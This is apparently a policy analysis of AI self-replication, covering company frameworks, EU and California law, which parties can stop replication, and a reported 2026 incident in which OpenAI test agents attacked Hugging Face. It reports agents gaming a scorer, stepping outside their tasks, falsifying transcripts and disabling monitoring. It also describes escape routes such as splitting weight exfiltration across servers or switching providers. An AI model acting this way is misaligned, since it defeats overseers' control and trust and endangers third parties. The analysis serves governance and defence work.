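OpenAI's testing rules are the most explicit of the three companies'. Evaluations should use the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also account for fine-tuning. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. But these rules are for Tracked Categories and don't oblige OpenAI to put the same effort into a replication test.

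A company can attribute a system's performance to a model, as OpenAI did with the cybersecurity threshold. The Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented model", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the Astra model had reached it. OpenAI says this means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Calling this a capability of Astra is reasonable, because anyone who misused the model would presumably supply the tools.

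OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the decision in August, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. The company described the change as part of a wider tightening of its standards and not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite would be an obvious time to reconsider where replication belongs in the framework.

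Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. The original May 2024 version had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed that threshold and focused on areas such as automated AI research and deceptive behaviour. It also committed the company to testing models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results would better reflect the systems people were likely to build. This commitment is useful, but less demanding than OpenAI's rule about the best available scaffolds.

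### Models, systems and users in EU law

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Yet Recital 110 lists models "self-replicating" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Taken literally, this attributes to the model something that only a system can do.

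The wording is less confused than it looks. Recital 110 also recognises that risk depends on a model's autonomy and its access to tools. And the same model may end up in thousands of systems, so it makes sense to ask its provider to consider what those systems could do. Recitals guide the interpretation of the law but create no duties themselves. Those are in the Act's articles, and they differ by role:

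| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it and report serious incidents |
| System provider | A company that offers an AI system under its own name | Extensive duties if the system's use is high-risk, and some transparency duties for others |
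| Deployer | A person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally | For high-risk uses, follow the instructions, oversee the system and monitor how it works |

One company can have all three roles. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. The ability to copy itself doesn't make a coding agent high-risk, so in practice the duties that concern replication fall on the model provider.

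They also apply only if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the line:

10^25 / (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^13

Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated in a third of its compliant runs at Palisade, is therefore probably below the threshold, unless Alibaba used far more data or did much more additional training. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it can use. A replication result would be a good reason to consider doing so.

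The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter distinguishes a model's capabilities, including self-replication, from its propensities and its "affordances", such as access to tools and computing power. Replication experiments need a similar separation. The Code also requires testers to match the skill of likely attackers and the conditions in which people will use the model, including comparable scaffolding and tools.

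How much weight replication gets still depends on how each company applies the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with both the Code and California law, has three tiers for loss of control, none of which mentions replication. The nearest example is in the highest tier, where a model can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". Palisade's agents faced no active countermeasures, so their success would not match that example. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and expects that they may change substantially.

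### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to whoever trained the model. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* notes that the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework every year, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A company that writes a scaffold but trains no models is not a frontier developer, however capable its agents are.

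The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, Anthropic explains, within 15 days. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
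- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

A successful replication test on isolated machines is none of these. Even an agent that copied its weights out of its developer's data centre might not qualify if nobody was hurt or deceived. That threshold seems too high, because the best time to report such an escape is before it does damage.

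The analysis also covers harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model "did not materially contribute" to it. The developer can't avoid responsibility just by showing that somebody else wrote the scaffold. It would have to show that the model made no material difference, as might be true if the scaffold contained a complete conventional worm. That argument would fail for Palisade's agents, because their success rates ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the model.

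### When another company supplies the scaffold

Suppose a developer tests its new model in its own scaffold, gets no working replicas in 50 runs, and publishes the result. Another company builds coding agents on the model through the developer's API. It adds some installation tools, repeats the test, and gets 20 working replicas in 50 runs. As in Palisade's tests of API models, the payload is an open-weight model. Both companies use isolated machines, and nobody is harmed. The developer is large enough for SB 53's heaviest duties, its model is above both compute thresholds, and it has signed the EU Code.

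The law probably doesn't require the scaffold company to report the result. Under the EU Act, the company is a system provider, and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would become a model provider if it modified the model using more than about a third of the original training compute, but writing a scaffold uses no training compute. California's law doesn't apply because the company hasn't trained a frontier model. The company's contract with the developer might still require it to share the result.

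The developer has no incident to report either, because nothing has gone wrong outside a test. But in the EU it has a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under the Code, it must keep looking for relevant evidence after release and update its report on the model when it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. New tools or new uses of the model in other systems can be such a reason. Once it learned of the 20 replicas, it would have to reassess the risk, tell the EU's AI Office if its conclusions had materially changed, and add safeguards if the risk was no longer acceptable.

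California law gives the developer more discretion. The developer must follow the framework it has published, so its obligations depend partly on what it chose to promise. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The original report is still true, because the model did fail in the developer's scaffold, and that doesn't rule out success in another. But if the developer had written that the model "cannot replicate", repeating that after learning of the new result could be misleading.

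Company policies would add little. If OpenAI were the developer, it should look at its evaluations again, because it has committed to following improvements in scaffolding. The result would also strengthen the case for making replication a Tracked Category. If Anthropic were the developer, it could include the result in its next Risk Report. Neither policy would require the company to withdraw the model or restrict the scaffold company's access because of this result alone.

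If one of the agents later escaped from a customer's network and caused a death, California's SB 53 would probably require the developer to report it as a loss of control of its model. The law would not require a report from the scaffold company, although that company built the agent and may understand the failure better. In the EU, the developer would have to report the death to the AI Office if its model had led to it.

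These rules put most of the responsibility on the company that trained the model. This makes sense because few companies train frontier models, so regulators can keep track of them, and because a safeguard built into the model protects every system that uses it. But the evidence about a new combination of model and scaffold often comes from somebody else, who has no duty to pass it on. Requiring system providers to report such results to the model's developer would be an easy improvement, at least for API models, where the developer can still act on them.

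If the scaffold company had used a small open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-27B, the model would probably have been below both compute thresholds. Neither law would then have required either company to report the result or assess the risk of replication, even though the agent could have copied its own weights.

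## Which party can prevent which kind of replication

Current laws put most of the duties on the company that trained the model, but other parties are sometimes better placed to stop replication. One way to stop it is to align the AI system, which means changing what it is disposed to do, mostly through training. The other is to restrict it by changing what it can reach, whatever its dispositions are.

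GPT-5.4's refusals in Palisade's tests presumably came from its training, so they are an example of aligning. Keeping Claude's weights where a customer's agent can't read them is a restriction, and so is a provider's content filter.

Trained dispositions are copied along with the weights, so they can protect every deployment. But they may not hold under an unfamiliar prompt, and anyone who has the weights can train them away. A restriction can hold even when a model tries to get around it, but only where somebody maintains it.

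The table rates what six parties could do in four cases. The model provider is the company whose servers run the model. For an API model, this is usually the developer. The ratings are judgements because no experiment has compared these measures.

| Party | API model copies its own weights | Open-weight model copies itself | One model installs another | Agent copies only its files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
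| Developer | Strong: guards the weights | Weak: others can remove refusals | Partial: trains the installing model to refuse | Partial: trains the model to refuse |
| Scaffold builder | Partial: builds in approval of commands | Weak: the operator can remove it | Weak: the operator can remove it | Weak: the operator can remove it |
| Operator | Strong inside the developer, where it sets permissions | Strong if willing: limits logins and network access | Strong if willing: the same limits | Strong if willing: the same limits |
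| Hosting company | Partial: shuts down escaped copies | Partial: shuts down rented machines | Partial: shuts down rented machines | Partial: closes the account |
| Model provider | Strong: usually the developer itself | None: the model needs no provider | Partial: cuts off an API model but not what it installed | Strong until the agent switches provider |
| Payment company | Weak: can only stop rent payments | Weak: no use against hijacked machines | Weak: no use against hijacked machines | Partial: blocks cards but not free hosting |

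### An API model's own weights

The developer can do the most to protect an API model's weights because it decides where to keep them. It can also limit how much data each server sends out. A million replies of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, while a large model's weights can take up a terabyte. If a server could send only 4 gigabytes a day, copying the weights from it would take about eight months. But an agent that controlled 100 servers could send a different part of the file from each and finish in two and a half days.

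A customer's agent normally has no route to the weights, so agents that work inside the company are the harder problem. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging among other things that such agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

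Administrator access to some systems isn't the same as access to the weights. But a developer can't assume that its restrictions will hold against its own agents, and if an agent copied itself within the data centre, outside parties probably wouldn't notice.

Guarding the weights file doesn't rule out a substitute either. Air and colleagues point out that a capable system might use distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or install a different model. If the original weights did get out, hosting companies could still try to stop a copy from running, since very large models need clusters of expensive GPUs that few companies rent out.

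### An open-weight model copying itself

The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, because it can't recall the file afterwards. It can train the model to refuse, but the refusals in Palisade's tests were inconsistent, and fine-tuning can remove them. The only measures it has that a later user can't undo are delaying the release and keeping the weights private.

Scaffold builders can make the agent ask a person for approval before it runs a command. Both public scaffolds in Palisade's tests have this feature, and the researchers switched it off. Approval protects reasonably well against accidents if the person reads the commands, but it does nothing against an operator who wants the agent to spread.

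An operator who doesn't want replication can usually prevent it easily by limiting the agent's credentials. Fudan's agents, for example, would probably all have failed if their login hadn't let them create a container. A spending limit also helps, since the GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour and a $50 limit would cover only 25 to 50 hours. But an agent that can break into other machines may find better credentials there, and a malicious operator won't set limits.

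After that, the task falls to whoever controls the machines the replicas run on. Air and colleagues list several signs a hosting company could look for, such as large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference servers and scanning of the network, though honest customers also produce most of these. Their agents moved the weights by several methods and set up each replica differently, so a detector that looked for one pattern would miss many replicas.

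Some replicators may still have weak points that defenders could use. In the Toronto worm, infected machines with little computing power send their queries to infected machines with GPUs, according to CleverHans Lab, which took part in the research. Cleaning the GPU machines would therefore leave many other infected machines without a working model until they found another.

### Quarantine by internet providers

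If replicas spread to household devices, there may be no hosting company to contact. Anthropic warns in its October study that such a replicator would have no central point to switch off. The study's partial solution is quarantine by internet providers, which cleared 92% of Mirai infections, compared with 74% without notification, La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues followed 220 customers with infected devices at a mid-sized European internet provider. The provider put some of them in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that reached only 41 approved domains and showed instructions for removing the infection. Others received only an email, which had no observable effect compared with no notification.

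Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notification, depending on the group, so the comparison with 74% uses the top of the range. After two weeks, 8 of every 100 infections remained with quarantine, compared with 26 to 42 without any notification. Only 5% of the customers who removed Mirai were infected again in the next five months.

That is a good result, but it probably overstates how well quarantine would work against an AI replicator. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, which may explain why so many infections disappeared without help. A replica that saved its weights and start-up instructions to a device's storage might survive a restart.

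The provider also quarantined only the customers it knew were infected. On a given day, its source of reports picked up only about 10% of the infected addresses that the researchers could see using a network of unused addresses. The 92% therefore describes only what happened after detection. Mirai was fairly easy to recognise because its scanning left a distinctive trace, and agents that write their own code might not leave such a uniform trace.

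Most customers didn't follow all the instructions either. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, studied 177 customers with Mirai-family infections. Among those who received a notification, 92% took at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24% took all five. Competing malware in the home reduced the probability of a successful clean-up by 54%. Often neither the customer nor the provider could tell which device was infected.

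Quarantine might work better against a model split across many devices. Suppose each copy needs 15 TV boxes, as Gemma did in Anthropic's experiment, and providers disconnect one infected box in ten at random. Only about 21% of the copies would keep all their boxes (0.9^15), and the others would have to find replacements before they could run again. Even poor detection could do considerable damage to such a replicator, although a model small enough to fit on one device would avoid this weakness.

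### One model installing another

When Claude installs Qwen on another machine, Anthropic can do more about it than Alibaba, which trained Qwen. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse, and it can also watch for the activity and block the account. Alibaba has already published the weights and has no connection to the machine that runs them.

If the provider blocks the account, Claude can't install more copies, but the Qwen servers it has already set up will keep running. Acting quickly therefore matters more here than with an agent that depends on its provider throughout. At 30 to 60 minutes per replication, Claude could install 24 to 48 copies if the provider took a day to act, even working on only one at a time.

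Replication is difficult for the provider to detect because installing an open-weight model is an ordinary engineering job. The break-in before it is easier to recognise as misuse, so a provider might do best to look for that. But an agent with a stolen login might not need to break in, and its commands could look much like an honest customer's.

If the installing model is open-weight, no provider can cut it off. The owner of the server it runs on could stop the spread, but a criminal owner would have no reason to. A site that distributes weights could refuse downloads to suspicious machines, but the agent could still copy them from the machine it was already using, as most of Palisade's successful agents did.

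### An agent copying only its files

A files-only agent needs a model provider for every step it takes, which gives the provider unusual power over it. The provider can stop every copy that uses an account by closing that account. It can also look for copies on different accounts by comparing prompts, since copies of the same OpenClaw agent would send nearly identical self-descriptions.

The agent could evade this by rewriting its files, switching to another provider or splitting a suspicious task into innocent-looking pieces. Providers could share information about the agents they block, but they would have no control over an agent that switched to an open-weight model on a rented machine.

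The scaffold builder has limited power to prevent replication. OpenClaw's developers can change its default settings, but the code is public, and by March 2026 people had made about 51,000 separate copies of the project. An agent could install an old version from any of them.

Hosting companies can shut down the agent's server once they know about it, but it is difficult to find because the agent uses little computing power and looks like any other web application that calls a language model. A host could look for servers that call language models frequently and then check what they are doing, although most will belong to legitimate customers.

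Payment companies can block a card and ask for proof of identity. That would stop some agents, but others could use free hosting or be paid in cryptocurrency, where issuing a new token may be quicker than shutting down an old one.

Even a well-coordinated shutdown may not last. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but within a year it was spreading again. People had to rebuild Emotet, whereas an agent that survived a shutdown could start copying itself again without help.

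### The GPT-4o personas

OpenAI has already suppressed something that spread by copying text. In 2025, some GPT-4o users developed close relationships with "awakened" personas like the one in the persona-transfer experiment. These personas persuaded users to share prompts that brought out the same character in other conversations, so they relied on people to do the copying, unlike the agents in replication tests.

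OpenAI first trained its models not to support such personas, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface despite protests. The training was an attempt at alignment, and the other two measures were restrictions.

The prompts are still available, but they generally don't reproduce the same character well on other models. OpenAI could end most of the spread because it controlled both the weights and the servers, it was willing to act, and no major competitor was offering to host the personas. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, users could have kept the original weights and ignored all three measures.

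The case is encouraging for API models but is weaker evidence about capable agents, because these personas couldn't rent a server or fine-tune a model for themselves. The suppression also took GPT-4o away from people who used it for other purposes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't replicate, but the dispute over who was responsible would be much the same if they had. OpenAI trained the models and ran the test, so it was both developer and operator.

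METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

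Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers but didn't submit them because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

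OpenAI failed both to restrict its agents and to align them. The software store wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and declined to take part. Proper isolation would probably have prevented the attack whatever the agents were inclined to do, and agents that kept to their assigned tasks wouldn't have attacked even if they could.

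METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Monitoring that relies on such transcripts is therefore less reliable than it appears, and better monitoring alone might not be enough next time.

The investigation wasn't designed to settle who was at fault. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. Some critics would prefer investigators who don't need the company's permission, like those who investigate transport accidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such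 incidents and investigate how training and deployment led to the most serious ones.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the state's lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI misled people about safety, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

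California mostly wants restrictions on OpenAI. Its suit would force the company to set up monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. This is sensible, because it is far easier for a court to check that a test environment is isolated than that a model has good dispositions. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, who belongs to a coalition of states that has also challenged OpenAI, likewise blames a badly managed security test. Both complaints mainly concern OpenAI as an operator, though California also objects to the development of models that cheat and deceive their monitors.

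OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, which partly supports this reply. But if the problem was widely known, it was also easier to foresee, which helps California's argument.

The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The more of those incidents OpenAI knew about before July, the more they support the claim of foreseeability. One alleged case, in which OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, dates from June. IBTimes UK says no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

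### Who should have the main duty

The case for putting the main duty on developers is that only they can shape a model's dispositions before anyone uses it, and they usually know the most about its abilities. California argues more broadly in its lawsuit that companies that develop AI models "bear the responsibility of doing so safely", like any other business.

A developer could reply that it doesn't choose its customers' passwords, scaffolds or instructions. This is a good reply when a customer gives an agent far more access than its task needs. It is weaker for API models, because the developer can monitor the customer's account and close it. It doesn't apply to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI also chose the access.

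For open-weight models, the developer's responsibility depends on when it could have acted. It can't reasonably be responsible for every altered copy of its model years after release. But it can foresee that people will remove refusals and build better scaffolds, so it should test the model with both changes before publishing the weights.

Others would put the main duty on operators, who decide what an agent can reach and what it should do. Operators can often prevent replication with one change to a login, and making them pay for any harm would encourage them to make that change. But many operators can't judge what a new model can do. Operators who want to cause harm will ignore the duty, and their victims may never find out who they are.

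OpenAI has argued for something closer to shared responsibility, though not in response to the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a "resilience ecosystem" in which many organisations and people help society withstand AI-driven disruptions. The Los Angeles Times reports that they compare this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws.

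The comparison is useful because no single party in the table can stop all four kinds of replication. But car makers still have to build safe cars and recall defective ones, however good the roads are. Unlike a car maker, a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

Shared responsibility can also leave each party waiting for the others. Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to be hard to expand because internet providers have weak incentives to offer it. The provider pays for staff and deals with angry customers, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere on the internet. In a talk on insecure household devices, Noroozian, a co-author of the 2021 study, listed making vendors bear the cost, asking internet providers to cut off access, and strengthening users' rights as three possible approaches. The same choice arises for AI replicators, with developers in place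 of vendors.

It is also unclear how much these companies should spend now on a danger that may not materialise. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is unknown but not zero. Cheap preparations, such as agreeing on whom to contact and testing a quarantine system, are easier to justify than constant inspection of customers' traffic, and they would also help against ordinary botnets.

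The developer should probably have the main duty to prevent replication by any model it keeps on its own servers, because it can change both the model's dispositions and its access. Operators should be responsible for the access they add. Neither rule helps much when a malicious operator runs a small open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls the model and the operator wants the agent to spread. Hosting companies and internet providers could still act, but they would need a legal duty or payment as an incentive.
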